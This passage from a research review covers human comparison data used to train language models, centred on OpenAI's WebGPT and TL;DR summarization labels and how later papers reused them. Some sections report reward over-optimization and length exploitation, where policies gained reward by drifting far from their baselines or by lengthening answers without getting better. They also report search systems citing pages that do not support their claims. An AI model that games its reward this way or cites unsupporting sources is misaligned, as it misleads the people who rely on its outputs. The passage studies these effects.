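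In comparisons with the imitation-trained model, evaluators chose best-of-64's answers 68% of the time and the reinforcement learning model's answers 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggested that best-of-64 did better partly because of the makeup of the comparison data and partly because it could visit many more websites and choose among the results with hindsight. Much of the original gap between reinforcement learning and imitation closed once the researchers tuned the imitation model properly.

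TruthfulQA measured truth more directly. The researchers cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens, because the test was designed for short answers, and had people grade them. The graders judged 75% of the answers true and 54% both true and informative. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, and one version of GPT-3 gave that answer to 49% of the questions. Cutting the answers accidentally left about 3% of them empty across the three sizes of WebGPT, and these also counted as true. WebGPT beat every GPT-3 model on both measures but did worse than people.

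The browser also helped with trivia questions. GPT-3 alone, after brief training on the format, gave exactly the right answer to 58.7% of the questions in a standard set. When it could read what WebGPT had written about each question, it got 69.5%. This version of WebGPT was trained by imitation and used no best-of-n selection, so the gain came from browsing and demonstrations rather than comparisons.

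### Citations in newer systems

AI products that search the web and cite their sources are now common, and researchers have tested how reliable the citations are. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 130 research questions to 14 models. They extracted each cited claim, fetched the page behind it, and had a language model judge whether the page supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

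Onweller and colleagues call this last measure "Fact Check" and describe it as factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports a claim, so a true claim fails if the page does not mention it and a false one passes if the page repeats it. WebGPT's answer about wishes could have passed. The scoring may also be harsh, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, when the writer may have meant it only for the last one.

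When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links and topics stayed as good as before. These two models differed so much that the size of the drop probably depends heavily on the model, and newer models have come out since.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of public search and research tools, found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% for the tools that write long research reports. A language model judged the citations, and its judgments correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of two human annotators. The audit also included questions on debated topics and counted an answer as one-sided if it lacked either arguments for or arguments against. GPT-5's research mode gave one-sided answers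 to 54.7% of these questions, and Microsoft Copilot's to 94.8%. This one-sidedness is close to what the WebGPT team had feared, though the audit doesn't show that training on people's choices caused it.

Whether people's choices would discourage bad citations depends on whether people check the citations. For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected more than 12,000 votes from people who put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search. On a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model sorted the citations by whether the page supported the claim. The researchers then used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning a vote. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so a one-unit advantage in either would raise the chance of winning an otherwise even contest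 from 50% to about 57%. Voters apparently rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, although these are correlations, and answers with many citations may have appealed to voters for other reasons.

WebGPT's labelers, by contrast, had instructions to check whether the sources supported the answer, and could see the quoted passages next to it. A study of researchers voting on answers to scientific questions comes closer to that situation, because they had access to the cited sources. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 of these comparisons and found that an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one standard deviation more variety in its sources made it 1.8 points more likely to win.

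These effects are small, and Hou and colleagues did not check whether the citations supported the claims. Still, the result suggests that extra citations do not sway every kind of judge. The four language models they tested as judges could not open the sources, yet they favored varied citations more strongly than the researchers did, by 5 to 7.5 points. A system trained on such judges' choices could score higher by citing a wider range of pages, whether or not those pages support its claims.

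## How many comparisons were collected and released

OpenAI published a label count for each project, but the counts measure different things. One label could be a quick choice among four short texts or a ten-minute judgment of two cited answers.

| Project | Published count | What one label is | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style tasks, 2019 | 5,000 per task for the main policies | Best of four continuations | Repeated labels and progress checks, but no quality-control questions |
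| Summaries, 2019 | 60,000 for each main policy | Best of four summaries | The same |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 64,832 | Better of two summaries | Training comparisons; evaluations come on top |
| Books, 2021 | About 100,000 | A comparison or a demonstration | Both kinds together, with no breakdown |
| WebGPT, 2021 | 21,548 comparisons and 6,209 demonstrations | Better of two answers, or one written answer | About 16,000 comparisons for training and 5,500 for evaluation only |

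The 2019 figures are higher than the number of different questions because Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five labelers each. The average question therefore received 1.2 labels (0.95 + 0.05 × 5), so 60,000 labels cover about 50,000 questions.

The 60,000 figure also covers only one policy. The five policies for each summarization dataset used 225,000 labels in total, or 450,000 across both datasets if no run reused another's labels. Some reuse was possible because several runs began with texts from the same starting model. The final evaluations of the summarizers used another 67,584 labels (11 pairings × 1,024 texts × 3 labelers × 2 datasets). The 2019 project probably used the most labels of the four.

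In the book project, Wu and colleagues usually had a labeler compare every pair among three summaries of the same text, which counts as three comparisons. A labeler who prefers A to B and B to C will nearly always prefer A to C, so the third choice adds little information. Because three summaries have only six possible orders, the researchers calculated that each set provides log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, compared with 3 bits for three unrelated choices.

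### Hours of work

WebGPT's labeling took roughly 5,100 hours, about 3,590 for comparisons and 1,550 for demonstrations. That is about two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

Stiennon and colleagues reported only "thousands of labeler hours" for the 2020 project. In the book project, labelers needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage of around 600 tokens and 1.5 minutes to choose between two summaries. Reddit posts had at most 512 tokens, so four minutes per comparison is a plausible guess, which gives a rough estimate of 4,300 hours for the 64,832 comparisons. Shorter posts would lower this estimate, and the notes labelers wrote before reading each post would raise it. For scale, training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, or 7,700 GPU-hours.

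The total labeling time for the books is much less certain. Writing a summary of a passage took 6.5 minutes including reading, and a comparison took 1.8 minutes when a labeler did three at once. Tasks higher in the tree took longer. The 100,000 labels would have taken about 3,000 hours if all had been comparisons of single passages, and 25,000 hours if all had been demonstrations at 15 minutes each.

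By the same timings, the 20,000 demonstrations in the book project's test of demonstrations against comparisons took about 2,170 hours to collect. An even mix of the two, which gave better results, took about 1,380 hours.

### Where the 2020 pairs came from

Stiennon and colleagues trained new reward models after each of four rounds of labeling, and chose which models to sample from by "what seemed best at the time". Their list of sources shows what each round added:

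| Round | New comparisons | Total | New sources of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,790 | 10,790 | Reddit users; a supervised baseline with 750 million parameters |
| 2 | 31,124 | 41,914 | Baselines with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters; best-of-8 |
| 3 | 5,231 | 47,145 | A newer small baseline; best-of-63; the first policy trained by reinforcement learning |
| 4 | 17,564 | 64,709 | The final baselines; best-of-n up to 512; three more reinforcement learning policies |

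The last total is 123 fewer than the 64,832 comparisons the researchers announced. They did not explain the gap, which is too small to matter.

| Pairing in the final training set | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written summary and supervised baseline | 21,484 | 33% |
| Human-written summary and best-of-n or reinforcement learning | 6,758 | 10% |
| Two summaries from supervised baselines | 19,166 | 30% |
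| Other pairs with at least one best-of-n or reinforcement learning summary | 17,301 | 27% |

Human-written summaries appear in about 44% of the pairs. They are useful because a comparison gives information only about the gap between two scores. If labelers had only compared summaries from the same model, no label would have shown directly whether one model wrote better than another. Labelers compared summaries from each of the 20 model sources, counting each best-of-n setting separately, with human-written ones. Some sources have few such pairs, with only 52 for best-of-512.

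Summaries from reinforcement learning policies appear in 14,680 pairs, or 23%. In 8,665 of these, more than half, both summaries came from the same policy. These same-policy pairs are the most similar to the texts that the reward model later scored, but they are also hard to judge. If they were as hard as the final policy's pairs, on which labelers agreed only 60% of the time, each label carried about 0.20 units of evidence, compared with 0.44 for an average label in the training set. This estimate assumes that the comparisons within each group were equally hard.

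The mix of sources also helps to explain why labelers in the over-optimization test came to dislike summaries that the reward model scored highly. The test used a reward model from the third round. By then, only 2,599 training pairs included reinforcement learning summaries, and those summaries all came from one policy with a KL divergence of 1.8 from its supervised baseline. The test pushed policies to a divergence of about 250, so the reward model was scoring texts very unlike any it had been trained on.

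Coverage was better by the fourth round. Most of the new reinforcement learning pairs came from two policies with divergences of 9.4 and 19.0, and the final policies, at 14 and 18, fell between them. But all the reinforcement learning policies that supplied training summaries had 1.3 billion parameters, so the reward model used to train the 6.7-billion-parameter policy was trained on no reinforcement learning summaries from a model that large. Summaries from the larger supervised baselines appeared in only about 7% of its pairs. This doesn't seem to have done much harm, since labelers liked the larger policy's summaries best.

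WebGPT's comparisons accumulated similarly. Nakano and colleagues sampled answers ad hoc from models of several sizes, mostly the largest, trained with various methods and settings. They collected many of the comparisons to evaluate models or tune settings, then added them to the training set to avoid wasting them.

### What more labels bought

To measure how much extra data helped, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out labels by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 1.8 points for each doubling of model size.

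Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, or three doublings, raised the reward model's agreement with labelers by a little over 3 percentage points. On the same trend, one more point would have taken roughly another 60,000 comparisons, or some 4,000 hours at four minutes each. Increasing the model from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters, about 2.4 doublings, added 4 points with no extra labels. The gap was about the same on news summaries, which neither model had trained on. The smaller model matched labelers 62.4% of the time and the larger one 66.5%.

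For WebGPT, unlike the 2020 summarization work, adding comparisons helped more than enlarging the reward model. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 points, while doubling the reward model's parameters raised it by only about 0.4, though the trend for model size was noisier. One likely reason is that they had about a quarter as many training comparisons as the 2020 team and much larger models. Collecting another 16,000 training comparisons to double their total would have taken about 2,700 hours.

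Doubling the number of WebGPT demonstrations raised the reward model score of the model trained on them by about 0.13 points. Applying the sigmoid function to that difference predicts that labelers would prefer the improved model's answers about 53% of the time, a small improvement for another 1,550 hours of work.

These curves mostly describe how well a reward model predicts labels. The 2019 experiments tested the finished summarizers instead, and the results are erratic:

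| Policy trained on 60,000 labels | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against the policy trained on 15,000 | 79% | 47% |
| Wins against the policy trained on 30,000 | 40% | 62% |

Ziegler and colleagues attributed this to noise and wrote that the ROUGE scores showed significant returns to more labels on both datasets. Their figures support that claim only for Reddit, where the average score rose from 10.1 to 11.0 to 11.2 as the number of labels increased. On news, the scores were 29.6, 27.0 and 28.7, so the policy with the fewest labels did best. With one training run for each amount of data, the experiment can't show whether the extra 45,000 labels helped.

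On the style tasks, 5,000 comparisons worked as well as 20,000, and even 2,500 were enough for cheerful text. The descriptive policy trained on 2,500 did poorly, which the researchers attributed to randomness in reinforcement learning.

### The 2020 files

OpenAI's most complete release came in 2020. Stiennon and colleagues put the labels online in two folders, one for comparisons and one for ratings on the four axes, with a website for browsing them. They also published their filtered Reddit posts and code for running their smaller models.

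The comparison files include evaluation data as well as the 64,832 training comparisons, so they contain more than 64,832 comparisons in total. Batches 3 to 10 contain the training data, and later batches are mainly for evaluation. In the release notes, the researchers call batches 3 to 10 the training data for "sup4", their name for the final supervised baseline. They must have meant the reward model "rm4", because a supervised baseline learns from human-written summaries, not from comparisons.

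Each record belongs to one of three splits. The researchers used "train" for training, "valid1" to choose between models during development, and "valid2" for the final evaluations, so that they would not test their models on the posts they had used to select them.

Each line of a comparison file holds one labeler's judgment. The published sample is the record about the car accident in the Netherlands, where the labeler preferred the driver's own summary:

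| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| id | t3_2vwp1w | Reddit's code for the post |
| subreddit | legaladvice | The forum |
| title and post | A question about Dutch law and the full account of the accident | What the labeler read |
| text, twice | The two summaries | What the labeler compared |
| policy, twice | sup4_ppo_rm3_kl10 and ref | Who or what wrote each summary |
| note, twice | One short sentence on each summary | The labeler's naive interpretation |
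| choice | 1 | The second summary, since counting starts at 0 |
| confidence | 8 | Position on the nine-point scale between the two summaries |
| worker | A code of 30 letters and digits | The labeler |
| batch and split | batch9 and train | Where the comparison belongs |

The "policy" field lets users sort comparisons by source. The name "ref" means the human-written summary. Another name, ending in "kl10", describes a policy that started from the fourth supervised baseline and was trained with PPO against the third round's reward model. The "kl10" could mean a KL penalty weight of 0.10, which the researchers used for a policy with a divergence of 3.8, or a divergence of about 10, which fits another policy at 9.4.

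The worker code links one person's choices across the dataset, but the record has no field for how long a comparison took, when the person made it, or whether that person was a paid labeler or a researcher.

The rating files have a similar layout, but each record has one summary instead of two. They also include the scores on the four axes and, for news, the article and the site it came from. The note field holds the labeler's comments on the summary.

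### What else OpenAI published

WebGPT's comparisons are available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. According to the *Dataset Card for WebGPT Comparisons*, the set contains the 19,578 comparisons that OpenAI had marked as suitable for reward modeling by the end of the project. That is 1,970 fewer than OpenAI collected. The card gives no criteria for suitability.

The WebGPT release contains about 3,600 more comparisons than the final reward models trained on, so it must include some that Nakano and colleagues had kept for evaluation. Because no field identifies them, someone who trains on the full release can't then use it to test on the original evaluation data.

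Each WebGPT record contains the question and its source, the two answers, and the passages the model collected for each. A score from −1 to 1 gives the strength of the preference for each answer, and the two scores add up to 0. The records also include the exact tokens the reward model received. They have no labeler codes, model names, or ratings of individual claims and sources, so they are much less useful than the 2020 files for studying how people made their choices. The release does not include the 6,209 demonstrations.

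The other two projects released less. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues published "some of the human labels" from their main experiments, without saying how many, and code for training with labels collected in advance. The code worked only with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, but the labels came from experiments with the 774-million-parameter version. Wu and colleagues published summaries from their models, along with the human-written summaries and ratings for the 40 test books. They did not announce a release of the training demonstrations and comparisons.

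The licensing is only partly clear. The original TL;DR dataset has a Creative Commons license (CC BY 4.0), which allows anyone to reuse it with credit. In the release notes for the 2020 labels, Stiennon and colleagues mention that license only for the original dataset. OpenAI's repository has its own license file, which a public index of code projects classifies only as "other". The WebGPT card lists no license.

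## What later researchers did with the released comparisons

OpenAI's 2020 comparisons became one of the most popular tests for methods of training language models on human preferences. Huang and colleagues, who rebuilt the 2020 project four years later, give two reasons. Summaries are short, so training takes little compute, and a bad summary usually has a recognizable fault, such as an invented fact or a missing point. The labels were also public, and Stiennon and colleagues had described each stage of their training, so researchers could adapt a known procedure to try a new method.

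Researchers usually call the comparisons "TL;DR", the name also used for the Reddit posts behind them. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) both count 93,000 comparisons for training and 86,000 for validation, but OpenAI announced only 64,832 for training. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues point out in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) that the training file also includes batch 15. This probably accounts for the difference. Anyone who trains a reward model on the whole file uses about 43% more comparisons than OpenAI did.

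### Rebuilding the 2020 models

Huang and colleagues used the openly available Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained supervised baselines on 116,722 posts with their human-written summaries, reward models on 92,858 comparisons, and policies with PPO on a million summaries. They used a single learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had tuned it separately for each stage, and they repeated every run with four random seeds.

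GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger policies also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI had released. This is good evidence that the 2020 method can be reproduced, but not that the new version is better, because both policies are more than twice the size of OpenAI's. The new policies beat their supervised baselines at every summary length, as OpenAI's had.

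The smallest models were less reliable. Two of the 1-billion-parameter policies reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. Their rewards rose, but GPT-3.5 rated their summaries above the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of their summaries ran words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The reward models of that size agreed with GPT-3.5 about 40% of the time, worse than chance, while the larger ones agreed 73% and 77% of the time.

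Huang and colleagues also had to guess at details that the 2020 paper left out. They noticed that OpenAI's released policy always finished its summaries within 48 tokens. They suspected that OpenAI had given a fixed score of −1 to any summary that had not ended by then, and they did the same.

### Uneven files

The validation comparisons differ from the training ones. Huang and colleagues counted 47 pairings of summary sources in the training file and 241 in the validation file, so a reward model is tested on many kinds of pairs that weren't in its training data. Some candidate summaries were also much longer than the human-written ones, at up to 169 tokens against a maximum of 53, counted with Pythia's tokenizer.

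The 6.9-billion-parameter reward models matched labelers on 69% of the validation comparisons overall, but on 63% in batch 14 and 77% in batch 18. The smallest reward models ranged from 51% to 77%. Papers that test on different batches could therefore report quite different accuracies for equally good models.

The confidence values, which run from certainty that the first summary is better to certainty that the second is, have caused more confusion. To get high-confidence comparisons for *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) kept those with values of 1, 2, 8 and 9, as OpenAI had.

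*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) instead describes a split at the median. The "high-confidence" comparisons had an average value of 7.31 and the "low-confidence" ones 2.67. A split like this mostly separates comparisons in which the labeler chose the second summary from those in which they chose the first. The average over all comparisons was 5.01, almost the middle of the scale, as expected if labelers favored neither position. The researchers also sorted the pairs by how much the two summaries' wording differed, so the two sets differ in difficulty, but probably not in how sure the labelers were.

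### Language models as labelers

Lee and colleagues at Google tested whether a language model could replace the labelers. They had PaLM 2 L, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2, relabel the training comparisons. The prompt included a definition of a good summary that used the same four axes as OpenAI's ratings. The model wrote out its reasoning, then gave a probability for each summary. It picked the same position in 18% of cases when the order of the summaries was reversed, compared with 56% for the smallest version of PaLM 2, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

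They then trained one reward model on the AI labels and another on OpenAI's human labels, and trained a policy against each. For each post, three people ranked the summaries without knowing which policy had written which. The researchers also estimated what the win rates would have been for summaries of equal length.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from AI labels against supervised baseline | 71% | 59% |
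| Policy from human labels against supervised baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Policy from AI labels against policy from human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Policy from the smallest AI labeler against supervised baseline | 68% | 59% |

The policies trained on human and AI labels were about equally good, and training on both kinds of labels did not help. The researchers estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67, not counting the cost of training labelers.

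Lee and colleagues found that PaLM 2 L agreed with OpenAI's labelers on 78% of comparisons, and set this beside the 73% to 77% agreement between labelers and researchers in 2020. The AI labeler had an advantage because they tested it only on high-confidence comparisons, which are easier. The reward model trained on AI labels agreed with held-out human labels 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels.

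That gap made no visible difference to the final summaries. The human labels were noisy too, matching researchers' judgments about three quarters of the time. A reward model learns the common tendency in tens of thousands of labels, so another noisy source can work about as well if its errors don't all lean the same way. The smallest AI labeler agreed with people only 62.7% of the time. By the rough rule that a label's evidence grows with (2p − 1)², where p is the agreement rate, each of its labels carried about a fifth as much evidence as one from PaLM 2 L. After the length adjustment, the policy trained on its labels still did as well against the baseline as PaLM 2 L's.

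Label quality still mattered in another test. Lee and colleagues wrote two prompts for PaLM 2 L, with 76.1% and 78.0% agreement. People preferred the policy from the better prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. Strangely, the reward model from the worse prompt was more accurate on held-out labels, at 77.9% against 74.2%. They trained only one policy for each prompt, so this could be luck, but it is a reason not to rely on reward model accuracy alone.

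The experiment still relied on human judgment. People wrote the definition of a good summary that the AI labeler followed, and they judged the results. When the researchers read the summaries themselves, they noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as a poster's age. The policy trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences and sometimes ended with "How do I get over this?" when the poster had not asked that. A blind ranking of 70 examples found no significant difference between the two policies in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

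### Human and synthetic data at the same price

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared what a fixed budget buys in human and synthetic comparisons. They priced a human comparison at $1.30, based on the cost of another project's crowd workers, and a synthetic one for summarization at about $0.02. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 51,500 synthetic ones. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter language model wrote the texts and two summaries of each, and a larger model chose between the summaries by a majority of 32 votes.

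They trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, first by imitating the preferred summaries and then by direct preference optimization. A language model judged the results against the preferred summaries in the TL;DR test set. With synthetic data, the models made most of their gains within the first $100. With human data, two of them barely improved until the budget reached $13,000, or 10,000 comparisons, and all three still did worse than with synthetic data. The best version of Llama-3.1-8B won 59% of the time after training on human data and 72% after training on synthetic data. Models trained on mixtures of the two won between 52% and 56% of the time.

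Qwen-2.5-7B, which could already summarize, got worse at first when trained on human comparisons. It won 41% of the time before training, 20% after 230 comparisons, 42% after 6,000, and 53% after 12,000.

This is a poor result for the 2020 data, but not necessarily for human labelers, because the two datasets contained different texts as well as different labels. A model trained on TL;DR learned to imitate summaries by Reddit users and by models from 2020, while one trained on the synthetic set learned to imitate a much newer model. The evaluation also compared each model's output with the preferred summaries from TL;DR, so a model that learned to write exactly like them would win only about half the time. A fairer test of the labelers would have people and a language model judge the same new summaries.

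### Length in the WebGPT comparisons

OpenAI's labelers had a mild preference for longer summaries. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar preference in the WebGPT comparisons, where labelers chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. A reward model trained on these comparisons matched labelers 61.5% of the time, only about six points better than always choosing the longer answer. Among eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length, so it favored longer answers much more strongly than the labelers did.

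They looked for the cause by tracking each comparison through training. The reward model continued to have low confidence on most of them. The comparisons it learned to predict confidently were mostly ones where the longer answer had won, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually favored the longer answer. A few easy examples may therefore have taught it to rely on length. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often removed the correlation, but also cut accuracy to 52.6%, close to guessing.

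PPO training against the original reward model lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, only about 2% of the gain in reward remained. That figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were similar in length. A heavier KL penalty kept the lengths closer, and about 15% of the gain then remained.

They then dropped the reward model altogether and trained a policy with the formula

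reward = 1 − | length / 156 − 1 |

One policy was trained with a reward based only on length, which gave an answer of 156 tokens a score of 1 and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens a score of 0.5. Language models acting as judges preferred this policy's answers to the supervised baseline's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the WebGPT reward model. Choosing the longest of eight baseline answers won only 48% of the time, although those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's, so something other than length must have improved during training. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty pushed the policy toward more descriptive answers, because repetitive padding would have drifted too far from the baseline.

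Length has a smaller but still large effect in summarization. When Lee and colleagues adjusted for length, the human-label policy's win rate over its baseline fell from 73% to 61%, which removed more than half of its lead in log-odds. In OpenAI's analysis, length explained about a third of the corresponding gap. This effect should not all be treated as bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often prefer detailed answers, which are naturally longer, so the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero.

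For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), researchers hired people to write ideal summaries of Reddit posts from the same dataset. These summaries averaged 41.0 tokens, while the Reddit users' own averaged 32.5.

### Labelers as individual users

Because each TL;DR comparison includes a code identifying its labeler, researchers have used the dataset to test personalized models, which learn what each user prefers. *LoRe* (2025) describes its test on the data as a summarization task on "real users". *One Adapts to Any* (2026) drops everyone with fewer than 50 comparisons, which leaves 40 labelers with an average of about 3,750 each. It treats 20 as known users, training on 100 or 150 comparisons from each, and the other 20 as new users, adapting to each with 50 comparisons. *PerSPL* (2026) uses the same division. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*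 (2026) picks one labeler at random and tests which questions would reveal that person's preferences fastest.

The release includes comparisons from more people than these studies use. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) counts 76 people, about twice the 36 whom OpenAI thanked by name. Some of the 76 may be OpenAI researchers, since the files do not distinguish researchers from others.

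These labelers are odd stand-ins for ordinary users, because OpenAI's training and screening had probably removed much of the variety that a personalized model should learn. The remaining differences may come from carelessness as much as taste. Most pairs also have only one label, so two labelers who seem to have different preferences may have judged different kinds of summaries. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* partly addresses this by using the same number of comparisons from each of the five busiest labelers, but this does not ensure that they judged the same pairs.

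Bakshi and colleagues used the labeler codes to test the Bradley–Terry model, on which reward models rely. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, they had found that votes between two versions of the same model were more one-sided than Bradley–Terry predicts, as if the score gap were 37% larger. They then used 177,467 TL;DR comparisons to look for the same effect between two summaries from one policy, allowing for some labelers being more consistent than others.

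Over the whole release, the gap between two such summaries counted 17% more than the gap between a human-written summary and a model's, which would turn a predicted 60% win rate into about 62%. But when the researchers analyzed the training and validation files separately, the estimates fell to 2% and 8%. Tests on simulated choices also produced errors about half as large as the 17% effect. The researchers called the result inconclusive and cautioned that the data come from 2020 summarizers and trained contractors.

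### Adding noise on purpose

TL;DR is also convenient for testing methods of coping with bad labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) reversed 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random and compared training methods on the altered data.

These tests are harsh because reversing a share f of the labels multiplies the evidence in each one by (1 − 2f)², which is 0.36 when f is 20% and 0.04 when f is 40%. At 40%, the highest level, the 92,858 training comparisons would carry about as much evidence as 3,700 of the original ones. The original labels were already noisy, so the true share of wrong labels is higher than the stated share. Random reversals also don't imitate habits that labelers share, such as their suspected preference in 2019 for copied sentences.

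### The data in 2025 and 2026

Many recent papers use TL;DR simply as a standard task. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) trains a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy to write summaries of at most 50 tokens and uses GPT-4 to compare them with the Reddit users' own. Those human-written summaries are now an easy baseline, since the policies that Lee and colleagues trained in 2023 already beat them 79% and 80% of the time. A higher win rate may still help to rank two training methods under the same judge, but it is weak evidence of how well either model summarizes.

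Researchers do not always look closely at the data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) removed samples of more than 1,024 tokens on the grounds that the Reddit posts are long. OpenAI had already removed posts of more than 512 tokens, so this filter can have changed very little. The dataset descriptions in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* give the number of comparisons and mention the news articles, but they do not mention that most posts are about relationships or that most pairs have a single label.

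The age of the summaries may be the most serious limitation, because newer ones are harder to tell apart. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two of the researchers judged 50 pairs, each with a new model's summary and one from the test set, and agreed on only 60%. The three annotators for *MA-RLHF* (2024), which tests a training method on both TL;DR and WebGPT data, agreed 64% of the time on 50 TL;DR examples. OpenAI's labelers had agreed on 72% of their training comparisons. With 50 examples the standard error is about 7 points, so the drop is uncertain, but it fits the argument in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that agreement depends heavily on how much two summaries differ in quality. A reward model trained on TL;DR learned mostly from larger differences than those it would have to judge in a current model's summaries.
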